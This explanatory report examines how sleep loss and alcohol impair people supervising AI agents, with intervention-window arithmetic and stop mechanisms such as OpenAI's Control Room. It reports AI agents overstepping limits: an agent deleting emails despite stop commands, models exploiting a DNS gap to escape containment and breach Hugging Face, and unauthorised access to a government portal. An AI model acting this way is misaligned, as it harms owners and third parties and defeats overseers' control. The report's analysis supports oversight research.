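Military personnel did about as well on a similar task when tired as when alert. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 trained people searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats in four sessions over about 24 hours. In three sessions, a program circled possible targets and they accepted or rejected each suggestion, much as a user answers a permission prompt. Participants found 79% of the main targets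 when alert and 78% at seven the next morning, when they rated their sleepiness at about 8 out of 9. They accepted 27% of the program's wrong suggestions when alert and 23% at the end.

However, they became worse at telling when they were right. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6, but their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. Smith and colleagues also scored how well confidence separated correct detections from false alarms, and this score fell from 0.75 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop is small, but it would matter to an overseer who double-checks only the decisions she feels unsure about.

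The program may have protected people from the effects of sleep loss, but the experiment can't show this because no tired person did the task without it. Practice may also have hidden a decline, since people finished in 73 minutes by the last session, down from 103.

### Changing a plan when the facts change

Sleep-deprived people can often still reason from the facts they are given. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* (2023), a review, reports that most studies found little effect on logical reasoning. Sleep-deprived people are worse at learning from the results of their choices. In one common test, players draw cards from several decks and must work out which decks lose money in the long run. Sleep-deprived players are less able to learn to pick the good ones.

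Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes an experiment in which Washington State University researchers tested whether sleep-deprived people can adapt when the right answer changes. Volunteers learned by trial and error which signals to respond to and which to ignore. The researchers then reversed the rule without telling them. People who had been awake for more than two days had great difficulty adapting. Hans Van Dongen, one of the researchers, says in the interview *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision Making* that the team wanted to understand why people sometimes manage perfectly well without sleep and sometimes don't. The reversal result suggests that people manage without sleep as long as nothing important changes.

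Psychologists call this problem "feedback blunting", because the results of a choice affect people less. The effect is partly physical, since good and bad outcomes produce a weaker skin response after total sleep loss, according to *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (2025). The paper's own experiment used shortened nights instead, and people pursued immediate rewards while paying less attention to how earlier choices had turned out.

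Sleep loss may weaken a person's response to negative feedback before it noticeably affects their attention. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (2024) reports that people made poorer use of negative feedback after only eight hours of deprivation, whereas the effects on mood and attention were consistent at 15 to 20 hours. If this is right, an overseer could pass an alertness test and still disregard an error message.

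Sleep loss should therefore make mistakes like Grigorev's more common, even if he was wide awake. A coding agent can change things many times in an hour, so its overseer has to update her understanding of the situation far more often than volunteers did in most of these experiments.

A nap may not fully restore a tired overseer's judgement. Researchers kept 40 people awake for 40 hours, then allowed them three hours in bed, and eight the next night. *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026) reports that reaction time recovered after the three hours, but people still made too many errors, including responding when they should have held back. The errors disappeared only after the full night. An overseer who returns to her agents after a nap might therefore feel quick again but still be too ready to press "approve".

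### How alcohol affects attention

Researchers can test alcohol against a convincing placebo, which they can't do with sleep loss. Jongen, Vuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Alcohol calibration of tests measuring skills related to car driving*, gave 24 healthy social drinkers a placebo and three doses of alcohol over two days, and tested them at each level. Neither the volunteers nor the testers knew the dose. The volunteers did eight tests, including the PVT and a divided-attention test. In the divided-attention test, they used a joystick to keep a moving bar centred while watching 24 small displays, and lifted a foot from a pedal whenever a "2" appeared.

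| BAC | Mean PVT reaction time | Mean reaction time with divided attention | Self-rated drunkenness before the tests (0–100) | Self-rated alertness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 261 ms | 1,873 ms | 8 | 69 |
| 0.02% | 268 ms | 1,996 ms | 29 | 64 |
| 0.05% | 275 ms | 1,988 ms | 39 | 66 |
| 0.08% | 286 ms | 2,082 ms | 51 | 56 |

Alcohol clearly slowed people on both tests at 0.05% and 0.08%. Jongen and colleagues also count the divided-attention result at 0.02% as significant, but it misses the stricter threshold they had set to allow for three comparisons. It is only a hint that one drink makes it harder to watch several things at once.

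A delay of a fifth of a second is far too short to matter to someone supervising an agent. The delays are useful mainly as a sign that attention is getting worse. The divided-attention test more closely matches the work of running several agents.

Alcohol had little effect on some other tests, such as switching between numbers and letters. Jongen and colleagues suggest that people can compensate for a sedating drug by making an extra effort during a two- or three-minute test, but find this harder over ten minutes. A drunk overseer might similarly make the effort to answer one alarming prompt well, then do badly over a whole evening. A quick sobriety test before work would tend to miss this impairment.

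Alcohol can also change how much evidence people want before they respond. In *Impairment of cognition, risk-taking, and self-perception by alcohol* (1989), a very large dose left people's skill at two video games intact but made them take more risks in the driving game. On a separate task, they became worse at distinguishing signals from background noise (a lower d′) and less cautious about reporting a signal. Bored watchers, by contrast, become more reluctant to report one. It is hard to say whether a less cautious overseer would stop the agent for no good reason or, if approving has become her habit, just approve faster.

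### Noticing one's own mistakes

An overseer who has just approved the wrong command may still have time to stop it if she realises her mistake. When people press the wrong button, a region near the front of the brain produces a distinctive electrical signal within a fraction of a second. In *Alcohol consumption impairs detection of performance errors in mediofrontal cortex*, Ridderinkhof, Elton, Snel and colleagues (2002) compared this signal after moderate doses of alcohol and after a placebo. The volunteers were 14 male social drinkers, according to Scientific American's *Moderate Alcohol Consumption Clouds Brain's Ability to Detect Mistakes*.

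*Errors and Action Monitoring*, a review, describes an experiment in which people took low doses of alcohol or a placebo, then did a conflict task, where misleading information points to the wrong answer. With alcohol, they were as accurate as with the placebo and only about 8 milliseconds slower, but the brain's error signal was weaker. Sober people also become harder to mislead just after making a mistake, and this improvement disappeared with alcohol.

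At low doses, people therefore made no more mistakes but were less likely to adjust after one. The reason is less clear, because a weaker brain signal could mean that people didn't notice the error or that they noticed and didn't mind. An overseer who hadn't noticed would need an alert, but one who didn't mind might ignore it.

The task also involved people's own slips when pressing buttons quickly. The experiment provides no evidence about spotting mistakes in an agent's work, which requires knowledge of that work. Its results are more relevant to the moment after a careless approval, when a sober person might question what they just allowed.

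### Planning and deciding after a drink

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Siegfried Streufert and his colleagues ran a series of experiments on drunk managers. The managers spent hours handling routine business and emergencies in a realistic simulation. The researchers fixed some of the events in advance so they could compare the same person drunk and sober. These experiments are the closest alcohol research comes to supervising an agent, because a manager also has to follow what is happening, decide when to act and keep a longer plan in mind.

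Streufert, Pogash and colleagues (1994), in *Alcohol and managerial performance*, tested 48 managers with breath alcohol levels of 0.05% and 0.10%. At 0.05%, their strategy and planning were already worse, though alcohol didn't affect how quickly or how often they acted until 0.10%. One simpler part of their work improved slightly at 0.05%, perhaps because they sensed that they were impaired and tried harder.

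Managers at 0.05% blood alcohol made decisions at their normal pace, so an observer could easily have thought they were fine. An overseer might likewise answer each prompt as quickly as usual while losing track of what the agent is supposed to achieve or which systems it must leave alone. A company that checked only her response times would miss the problem.

In an earlier experiment, Streufert, Pogash and colleagues (1993, *Alcohol and Complex Functioning*) followed 25 managers doing a simulation over six hours as their alcohol level rose to nearly 0.10% and then fell. Alcohol narrowed the range of approaches they considered. Their ability to combine decisions into a strategy got worse only after their alcohol level started to fall, which runs against the common idea that the worst is over once a person begins to sober up. The managers also did the simulation on a placebo day, so ordinary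 tiredness in the last two hours is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These findings all come from one research group using similar simulations, and the managers weren't checking a machine's work. Still, people in both experiments planned worse after drinking, and an overseer needs that skill when each step an agent takes looks reasonable but the overall direction is wrong.

### The morning after

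In *Alcohol Hangover and Managerial Effectiveness* (1995), Streufert, Pogash and colleagues had 21 male managers drink to a breath alcohol level of 0.10% in the evening and do a decision-making simulation the next morning, after the alcohol had left their bodies. The men felt unwell and rated their performance as impaired, but the researchers found no decline on any measure of decision-making.

In *The Impact of Alcohol Hangover on Simulated Driving Performance*, Alford, Broom and colleagues (2020) had 52 people drive a 20-minute simulated commute on two mornings, one after a night of social drinking and one after a night without alcohol. On the morning after drinking, they responded more slowly to a side task, missed more of its signals and left their lane more often. The results were broadly similar for the 26 people whose breath alcohol had returned to zero.

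The two results may both be right. Driving through busy streets while watching for symbols requires constant attention, whereas a manager can pause to think. The drivers also chose how much to drink, and some couldn't remember how much they had drunk, so many may have gone well past 0.10%. They probably slept less too. With only 21 managers, the researchers could also have missed a modest decline. A hangover is therefore probably more dangerous for someone watching an agent live than for someone reviewing its plan.

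The other 26 drivers still had alcohol in their blood, 0.047% on average. They rated their hangovers slightly milder than the drivers with none did (4.3 against 5.1 out of 10). That difference may be due to chance, but feeling reasonably well the next morning is still poor evidence of being sober.

### Is a night awake like being drunk?

In 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid published a comparison of sleep loss and alcohol in *Nature* that people often quote as a conversion table. Forty volunteers did a hand-eye tracking task on a computer, once while staying awake for 28 hours and once while drinking until their blood alcohol concentration (BAC) reached about 0.10%. Their performance fell by about 1.16% for every extra 0.01% of BAC, and by about 0.74% for every hour awake between the 10th and the 26th. By matching the two declines, Dawson and Reid estimated that 17 hours awake, such as from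 7 a.m. to midnight, was equivalent to a BAC of about 0.05%, and 24 hours to about 0.10%.

Comparing tiredness to drunkenness makes the danger vivid, but the equivalent alcohol level depends on the task, and results can differ widely even on the same test. In Jongen and colleagues' experiment, a BAC of 0.08%, the US drink-drive limit, slowed PVT reactions by 25 milliseconds. They cite another study in which partial sleep loss slowed reactions by 95 milliseconds, which looks much worse. But the students who supervised the life-support system were only 16 milliseconds slower after more than 20 hours awake, which would put them between 0.05% and 0.08%.

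Those students were also less likely to accept the assistant's wrong diagnosis than when they were rested, which nobody would predict from a BAC of 0.05%. Some other experiments have also found that sleep-deprived people take fewer risks, whereas drinkers in the 1989 driving game took more. A tired person and a drunk person with the same score on a tracking task could therefore make opposite mistakes when asked to approve a risky command. Jongen and colleagues warn that alcohol, sleep loss and sedating drugs can have different kinds of effects.

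The same caution applies to medicines. Jongen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who took 10 mg of the sleeping pill zolpidem in the middle of the night were 184 milliseconds slower on the divided-attention test the next morning, a delay they compare to a BAC of 0.08%. Another sleeping pill, zopiclone, taken at bedtime, slowed people by 123 milliseconds. That matches the average delay at 0.02%, but the delay at 0.05% was nearly identical. The figures are good evidence that a sleeping pill can still affect attention the next day, but converting them into alcohol levels adds little.

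### Do impaired people know it?

A company may not be able to rely on overseers to stop when they are unfit to supervise, because drinkers generally know that they have been drinking but can still think it has made no difference. Jongen and colleagues' volunteers felt drunker with each dose and picked the right BAC from four options 56% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. But at 0.05% they did not feel significantly less alert, even though their reactions had slowed.

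Garrisson, Scholey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance*, had 17 people drive a simulated motorway for an hour after a placebo and after two doses of alcohol, then rate how well they had driven. At an average BAC of 0.07%, the car weaved about 4 centimetres more than with the placebo, an increase of nearly a fifth, and the drivers made more errors on a separate reaction test. Their average rating fell only from 58 to 55 out of 100, where 50 meant driving normally, so on average they still thought they had driven slightly better than normal.

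Garrisson and colleagues conclude that the drivers were unaware of their impairment. This is plausible, but ratings varied so much between people that an experiment with 17 drivers could have missed a moderate loss of confidence. Other studies the paper reviews have mixed results. People couldn't judge the change in their driving at 0.05%, but they recognised that they were impaired at 0.08% to 0.09%. When researchers gave them a simultaneous second task, they no longer recognised their impairment, even though the distraction made their driving worse. An overseer who is also answering messages is in a similar position.

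People may judge their blood alcohol level less accurately as they drink more. Alford and colleagues note that estimates can be accurate or too high below about 0.08%, but tend to be too low above it. If so, people become less likely to realise they need to stop as they get drunker.

Tired people seem to have a different problem. The military personnel in Smith and colleagues' experiment knew they were extremely sleepy but became worse at telling which of their decisions were wrong. The hungover managers, by contrast, thought their decisions were worse than they were. Feeling awful is therefore also an unreliable guide to how good one's decisions are, though underrating them is the safer error.

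A rule such as "stop when you no longer feel fit" depends on the kind of judgement that impairment affects. It would probably stop someone who is fighting sleep but not someone who has had two or three drinks. A rule based on facts would work better, such as approving no deletions after any alcohol or after 17 hours awake. The exact number of hours matters less than choosing it while rested. A limit on the number of drinks would be harder to follow because people may lose count.

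Someone alone at home can still break such a rule, but companies have more options. Mitchell and colleagues point out that scheduled breaks, rotation between tasks and later audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so they keep working as that judgement gets worse. A drawback of fixed rules is that they would have sent home the students who were checking most carefully at 4 a.m. For irreversible actions, fixed rules are usually still worth having, because waiting until morning does much less harm than losing a database.

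### How good is the evidence for each step?

The ratings below show how strong the evidence is that sleep loss, or alcohol up to a BAC of about 0.10%, impairs each step of an intervention. They would all be lower if only evidence from people supervising AI agents counted.

| Step | Sleep loss | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | **Strong** for rare signals without an alarm. **Weak** when a program points to the problem, since Smith and colleagues found no drop in detection | **Strong** at 0.05% and above for sustained and divided attention. **Weak** at 0.02% |
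| Understand | **Moderate.** People adapt poorly when facts change, but logical reasoning mostly survives | **Moderate.** Managers considered fewer approaches and planned worse, but nobody tested their understanding of a machine's work |
| Decide | **Mixed.** People learn less from bad outcomes, but tired students checked an assistant's advice more carefully | **Moderate.** Strategy was worse at 0.05%, and a very large dose increased risk-taking in a game |
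| Act | **Weak** for pressing a stop key, where delays are tiny. **Moderate** for taking over, based on programming and manual control | **Weak** for pressing a stop key. **Moderate** for taking over, based mainly on drivers at 0.08% |
| Take effect | **None.** The delay depends on the machine | **None.** The delay depends on the machine |

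## How much time is there to stop an AI agent, and how much does a person need?

An overseer who has been drinking or hasn't slept can still stop an agent if its mistake takes long enough to do damage. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of an agent's error and the point after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm. An intervention succeeds if all five of its steps fit inside that window:

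time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect ≤ intervention window

The time available to stop an agent starts running when the first sign of trouble appears, even if nobody sees it. A driver's time starts with a signal she can hardly miss, so she spends little of it noticing, but an agent's overseer can lose all of hers before she looks at the screen. She also can't tell how much time she has, because an odd-looking command might leave her a day to sort things out or no time at all.

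### Why some mistakes leave seconds and others days

A person has almost no time to stop a single irreversible command. Anthropic describes a long-running session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the small units that run programs on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training jobs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Without that check, someone watching the screen would have seen the first command at about the moment it took effect.

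Even an alert person can prevent this kind of harm only if the agent waits for her approval before running the command. A permission prompt makes it wait by staying open until she answers. Slow reactions then don't matter, but she still has to recognise the danger, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

A bulk action, such as deleting thousands of files one after another, leaves more time. Each file has its own window, so the loss grows with the delay:

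items lost = items deleted per second × seconds until the agent stops

An agent that deletes two emails a second will delete 120 if a person takes one minute to stop it and 600 if they take five. Stopping it late still saves the remaining emails, which isn't possible when a single command does all the damage at once.

A person may have days to catch an agent's mistake if nobody has released the work yet. If an agent writes a billing program that ignores refunds, the harm begins when customers receive wrong bills, so a tired reviewer can sleep and check the code in the morning before it is released. But more time doesn't guarantee that she will find the mistake, as Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed.

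An overseer can also have more time than they think, as Grigorev learned when Amazon found a copy of his database. He didn't know the copy existed, so he couldn't have counted on it.

### Could an alert person have stopped it?

Summer Yue, the Meta director whose agent ignored her stop commands, was alert and watching when it began deleting her emails in February 2026. She had first tried the agent, OpenClaw, on a small test inbox, where it earned her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails without asking. Yue believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent's software condenses the record of a long session to make room and can lose instructions.

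Stop commands from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer, a Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post that PC Gamer (2026) reproduced.

So an alert person did stop this agent, but late. If she had been sitting at the Mac, she would probably have saved many more emails. A few drinks might have slowed her down a little, but if she had been asleep, she might have lost every email the agent was going to delete.

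In a second incident, people had plenty of time to intervene and didn't use it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model in training was trying to work out who had written a blog post. OpenAI had meant to cut it off from the internet, but the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but continued for about another two and a half hours, until somebody stopped it by hand. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that there was confusion over whether to stop it.

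The first contact with the chatbot came before the alert, so nobody could have prevented it. But the person who acknowledged the alert could in principle have ended the run more than two hours earlier. Neither account suggests that this person was tired or drunk. The delay seems to have come from a failed mechanism and an unclear rule about who should stop what.

Other alerts misled people about what had happened. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found further cases of agents reaching outside services through DNS. In some of them, the agent didn't get the information it wanted, and people took this as a sign that it hadn't got out, even though it had. An overseer who makes this mistake may close the alert within a minute, without using the rest of the time available to intervene.

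The longest window comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an improved monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. With that alert, an engineer could have slept for eight hours and still had more than 22 hours to intervene.

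A replay overstates how well the monitoring system works, because OpenAI improved it after learning what had gone wrong. It also doesn't show what a responder would have done with the alert. Still, it shows that a serious incident can leave enough time for even a badly impaired person to intervene, provided something alerts them and they don't dismiss it. No responder could have known that the window was 30 hours long, so going to bed would still have been reckless.

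Sometimes nobody notices what an agent has done until long afterwards, when even a fast reviewer is too late to prevent it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal and opened some private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI identified the incident only on 11 August, 54 days later, during a review of its models' activity. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

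### What happens in the 35 seconds after a stop order

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to stop its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

The system stops a research job by cutting off its access to the model. Each job gets an identification number when it starts and must send it with every request for more text from the model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After a stop order, Control Room withdraws the permission and the software refuses further requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay comes from a cache, which temporarily stores recent answers so that the software doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

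Because the stop mechanism is there, it doesn't depend on each experiment's code, which researchers change often and sometimes break. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request until somebody repairs it, which engineers call failing closed.

Stopping the model does not necessarily stop everything it started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A deletion that the agent has already sent to another company's server would presumably continue as well. Thirty-five seconds is also too long for the fastest accidents, such as the nine-second deletion of a company's database in Wang and colleagues' collection.

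The 35 seconds also start only when Control Room receives the order. Before that, a person or a system has to notice the problem and decide to stop the job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set targets for those steps in August. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity.

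| Stage | OpenAI's target | The September run |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Investigate and decide | 30 minutes | About two and a half hours from a person's first response to the stop |
| Stop the model's output | 35 seconds, since November | Included above; the automatic stop failed |

If every stage took as long as its target allows, an hour would pass before the order, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. Eliminating them would hardly help when a person gives the order. It would help much more when the monitoring system gives the order itself, which Diario TI says it can now do if an alert is severe enough.

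The August rule helps an uncertain overseer because it tells her what to do if she still can't decide after half an hour. But somebody has to carry out the pause. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the process relied on people responding to an automated page, and that OpenAI's eventual goal was fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. If the person on duty has fallen asleep, the run won't be paused until somebody else answers the page.

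Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so it wouldn't help someone running an agent on a laptop. That person may be able to stop the agent with one key, faster than OpenAI can, if she is at the keyboard, but she has no security team to call her when she is away.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent moves the wrong customer records into a folder that the system empties permanently after ten minutes. The overseer can recover everything if she stops the process within that ten-minute window. Suppose also that being impaired doubles the time she takes on every step that depends on her. The times in this example are invented, except for the last step, which uses OpenAI's 35-second maximum.

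| Step after noticing | Rested overseer | Impaired overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 60 s | 120 s |
| Decide | 20 s | 40 s |
| Act | 5 s | 10 s |
| Take effect | 35 s | 35 s |
| Total | 2 min | 3 min 25 s |

Doubling these times is a pessimistic assumption. In Jongen and colleagues' experiment, a BAC of 0.08% slowed simple reactions by only about 10%, although alcohol may well slow understanding more than it slows reactions.

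How long she takes to notice depends on how often she looks. If she checks the screen every five minutes and the error starts at a random moment, she will see it somewhere between zero and five minutes later. Assuming she recognises it the first time she looks, her chance of stopping it in time is

chance = (window − time needed after noticing) ÷ time between looks

with a maximum of 100% and a minimum of zero. A rested person who looks every 20 minutes, for example, has a chance of (10 − 2) ÷ 20, or 40%.

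Even a rested person may look straight at an error and miss it, so the last column is based on an assumed 50% chance of noticing the problem with each look.

| Overseer | Time between looks | Chance if she recognises it at once | Chance if each look reveals it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 5 min | 100% | 65% |
| Slower at every step | 5 min | 100% | 58% |
| Normal speed, but looks less often | 20 min | 40% | 20% |
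| Slower and looks less often | 20 min | 33% | 16% |

In this example, thinking at half speed lowers the overseer's chance by at most seven percentage points, while checking a quarter as often lowers it by at least 42. A slow person who keeps checking does much better than a quick person distracted by television.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often drunk or tired people check on an agent, so the 20-minute figure could be badly wrong. Fatigue and distraction could plausibly produce gaps that long, since tired people doze off and distracted people turn to other things. Alcohol's effect is harder to guess. A person drinking alone at her desk may watch the agent closely, but at a party she may forget it is running.

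Slower thinking matters more when the window is short. If the window is three minutes and the overseer checks every five minutes, a rested overseer has a 20% chance of stopping the agent in time. An impaired one has no chance, because she needs three minutes and 25 seconds to stop it after noticing the problem. Both would do better to stop the agent first and work out the problem afterwards, as Grigorev did in his first intervention. This raises the rested overseer's chance to 40% and the impaired one's to 32%, so the impaired overseer gains more.

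An alarm can give an overseer who isn't watching enough time to intervene. Suppose it goes off one minute after the error begins in the ten-minute example. The slower overseer needs another 3 minutes and 25 seconds, which leaves her more than five minutes to spare. If she is asleep and takes five minutes to wake up and reach the computer, she finishes with only 35 seconds left. Five minutes is optimistic if she has muted her phone, and she may be too groggy to understand the alarm as quickly as the example assumes.

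### When nobody is watching

Some companies leave agents running all night. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses them for research that engineers can look at in the morning, according to Anthropic. It runs the agents in auto mode, so they don't have to wait for approval.

Most agent runs are much shorter. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But the longest runs grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026, when the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. These figures predate auto mode, which Anthropic now promotes partly as a way to leave agents working for hours.

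Agents can also finish much bigger jobs than they could a year ago. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An agent may finish such a task much sooner, so an engineer could arrive in the morning to find several days' worth of work to check. Even if checking it takes only a tenth as long as doing it herself, she would need nearly three hours.

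Longer runs also give an agent more chances to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this point about a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring access, the company added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control.

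A sleeping overseer has almost no chance of stopping a fast mistake. Suppose an error that can be stopped only within ten minutes starts at a random moment during an eight-hour night. The rested overseer from the example will stop it only if it starts in the last eight minutes before she checks in the morning, so her chance is (10 − 2) ÷ 480, or under 2%. An impaired overseer who stays awake and checks every 20 minutes has a 33% chance under the same assumptions.

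But staying up half-drunk to watch an agent isn't necessarily safer than going to bed. Nuro's agents submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that take effect only when somebody accepts them. A mistake in a pull request can wait until morning, when the engineer has slept and is more likely to find it. If she accepts the change at 2 a.m., she loses that extra time to catch the mistake before it takes effect.

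Pull requests delay only the finished code. While writing that code overnight, the agent may also run commands that delete files, change a database or send messages, and those take effect before anyone reviews the code the next day. The overnight arrangement is therefore fairly safe when the agent can't reach anything valuable, but much riskier when it has the passwords to a live system, however careful the review is.

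### Systems that don't rely on a quick human

Experience in other industries shows that people diagnose problems slowly even when a lot of money is at stake. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after its software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm.

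Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight trading servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, unused function. When the market opened at 9.30 a.m., incoming orders activated that function, and the server began sending buy and sell orders without stopping. Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks when it should have been handling 212 customer orders.

The first sign had come almost an hour and a half earlier, at about 8.01 a.m., when an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned an error involving the old function. It sent 97 of them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so most of the time for stepping in had passed before anyone knew there was a problem.

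Knight's staff then noticed that something was wrong but couldn't work out what. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too and made things worse. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million for every minute the software ran.

Knight's engineers made the mistake of trying to repair the system while it was still trading, which required the right diagnosis. To disconnect the servers from the market, they only needed to know that something was badly wrong. The SEC criticised Knight for having no adequate procedures to guide staff in such an incident. Nobody suggested that the engineers were drunk or exhausted, and a tired person would need those procedures even more.

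Stock exchanges use automatic pauses that don't require anyone to diagnose the problem first. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then mostly recovered. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. According to the regulators' joint report, prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause interrupted automated selling and gave buyers time to come back, though five seconds is too short for a person to find out what has gone wrong.

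Longer pauses give people time to think. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3.25 p.m. The rule depends on a number that a computer can measure, so it works the same whether or not the traders are rested.

Nuclear regulators go further and assume that operators may do nothing useful at first. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why. At about 4 a.m., a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency flow of water into the reactor. Nobody shut off the leak for more than two hours.

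Germany's "30-minute rule" requires automatic systems to control the accidents that a plant is designed to withstand, without help from operators for the first half hour. In the United States, the engineering standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum delays before designers may count on an operator's action. Operators may act sooner if they know what to do, but the safety calculation has to work even if they don't.

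OpenAI's August procedure also allows 30 minutes for diagnosis, but the suspicious activity may continue while staff decide whether the alert is genuine. If an impaired responder uses the full half hour, the delay may do a great deal of harm. The same delay would do no harm in a German reactor, where automatic systems have already made the situation safe.

Containment makes this difference smaller. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes running frontier training without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, so that one failure doesn't immediately let a model reach the outside world. If the layers hold, they give the responder time, much as a reactor's automatic cooling does, but in September one of the layers had a gap.

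Stopping first also has a downside, because an exchange that pauses too readily prevents people from trading, and an agent that stops at every oddity may never finish its work. Still, for most users, losing a few hours of an agent's time is much less harmful than losing a database, so an automatic pause can be worthwhile even if it is wrong fairly often.

An automatic pause also needs a measurable trigger. A limit on how many emails an agent may delete per minute would probably have saved most of Yue's inbox. A similar limit wouldn't have helped Grigorev, whose agent deleted a live database with one command. He would have needed a rule that agents may not delete live databases at all.

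## How does supervising an agent while impaired differ from driving while impaired?

In the United States, 15,861 people died in alcohol-related crashes in 2022, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Drive Sober*. Nobody seems to keep a similar count of the harm that drunk people do while supervising AI agents. Most of the evidence on impaired people taking over from a machine comes from driving, so it matters whether supervising an agent leaves more or less room for error than driving a car.

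### Why an agent may be more forgiving

An agent that has asked for permission can wait all night, and its user usually loses only time. If she realises she is too drunk to judge the request, she can close the laptop and go to bed. A driver who realises halfway home that she is too drunk to drive has to keep going at least until she finds somewhere to stop, because the car keeps moving while she decides.

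The user can also postpone some decisions until she is no longer impaired. She can approve a change to a draft at midnight and leave a payment until she is sober, but a driver can't leave the difficult junctions on a route until morning. Many of the agent's actions can also be checked or undone later, for example through a colleague's review or a saved earlier version. Slow or clumsy hands can cause a driver to crash, but they make little difference to someone answering a prompt.

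On this view, using an agent while drunk is more like writing emails drunk than driving drunk, because the work may be bad but does little harm until somebody sends it.

### Why it may be less forgiving

A drunk driver can still recognize a pedestrian in the road by sight, but someone supervising an agent has to work out the danger from text, because a dangerous command can look just like a safe one. That takes judgement, which alcohol can impair without noticeably slowing them.

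The effects of an approval can outlast the drinking. If a drunk user tells an agent to stop asking before it runs a certain kind of command, that permission may still be in force the following week. The agent could then, without asking, do something she would have refused when sober. One approval can also affect many people, since emailing every customer takes the same keypress as emailing one.

Someone supervising an agent while drunk gets no warning from her surroundings. A drunk driver may hear horns or complaints from passengers. Friends may also take a driver's keys before she sets off, but few people would take away a friend's laptop. This lack of social pressure probably makes supervising an agent while drunk more common, but no study seems to have measured it.

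### Comparing the two point by point

In this table, a difference is "established" if an experiment, a documented incident or the way the products work shows it, and "plausible" if it rests mainly on reasoning. Even for established differences, we don't know how much impairment matters, because nobody has tested impaired people supervising agents.

| | Automated car | AI agent | More forgiving | Is the difference established? |
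|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe waiting state | Has to stop in traffic or reach a safe place | Can wait at a prompt for hours | Agent, usually | Established for prompts, only plausible for tasks stopped midway |
| Visibility of the hazard | Usually visible on the road | Often hidden in a command or in code | Car | Established |
| Skill required | Common, and tested before anyone gets a licence | Depends on the task, usually with no test | Car | Plausible |
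| Length of the window | Usually seconds | From no time at all to days | Agent, sometimes | Established that it varies more; the typical length is unknown |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | From one click to impossible | Agent | Plausible; nobody has counted how many actions people can undo |
| Frequency of failures | Takeover requests are fairly rare and usually matter | Prompts are frequent and rarely matter | Car | Established for requests; the rate of real failures is unknown |
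| Machines watched | One | One or several | Car | Established |
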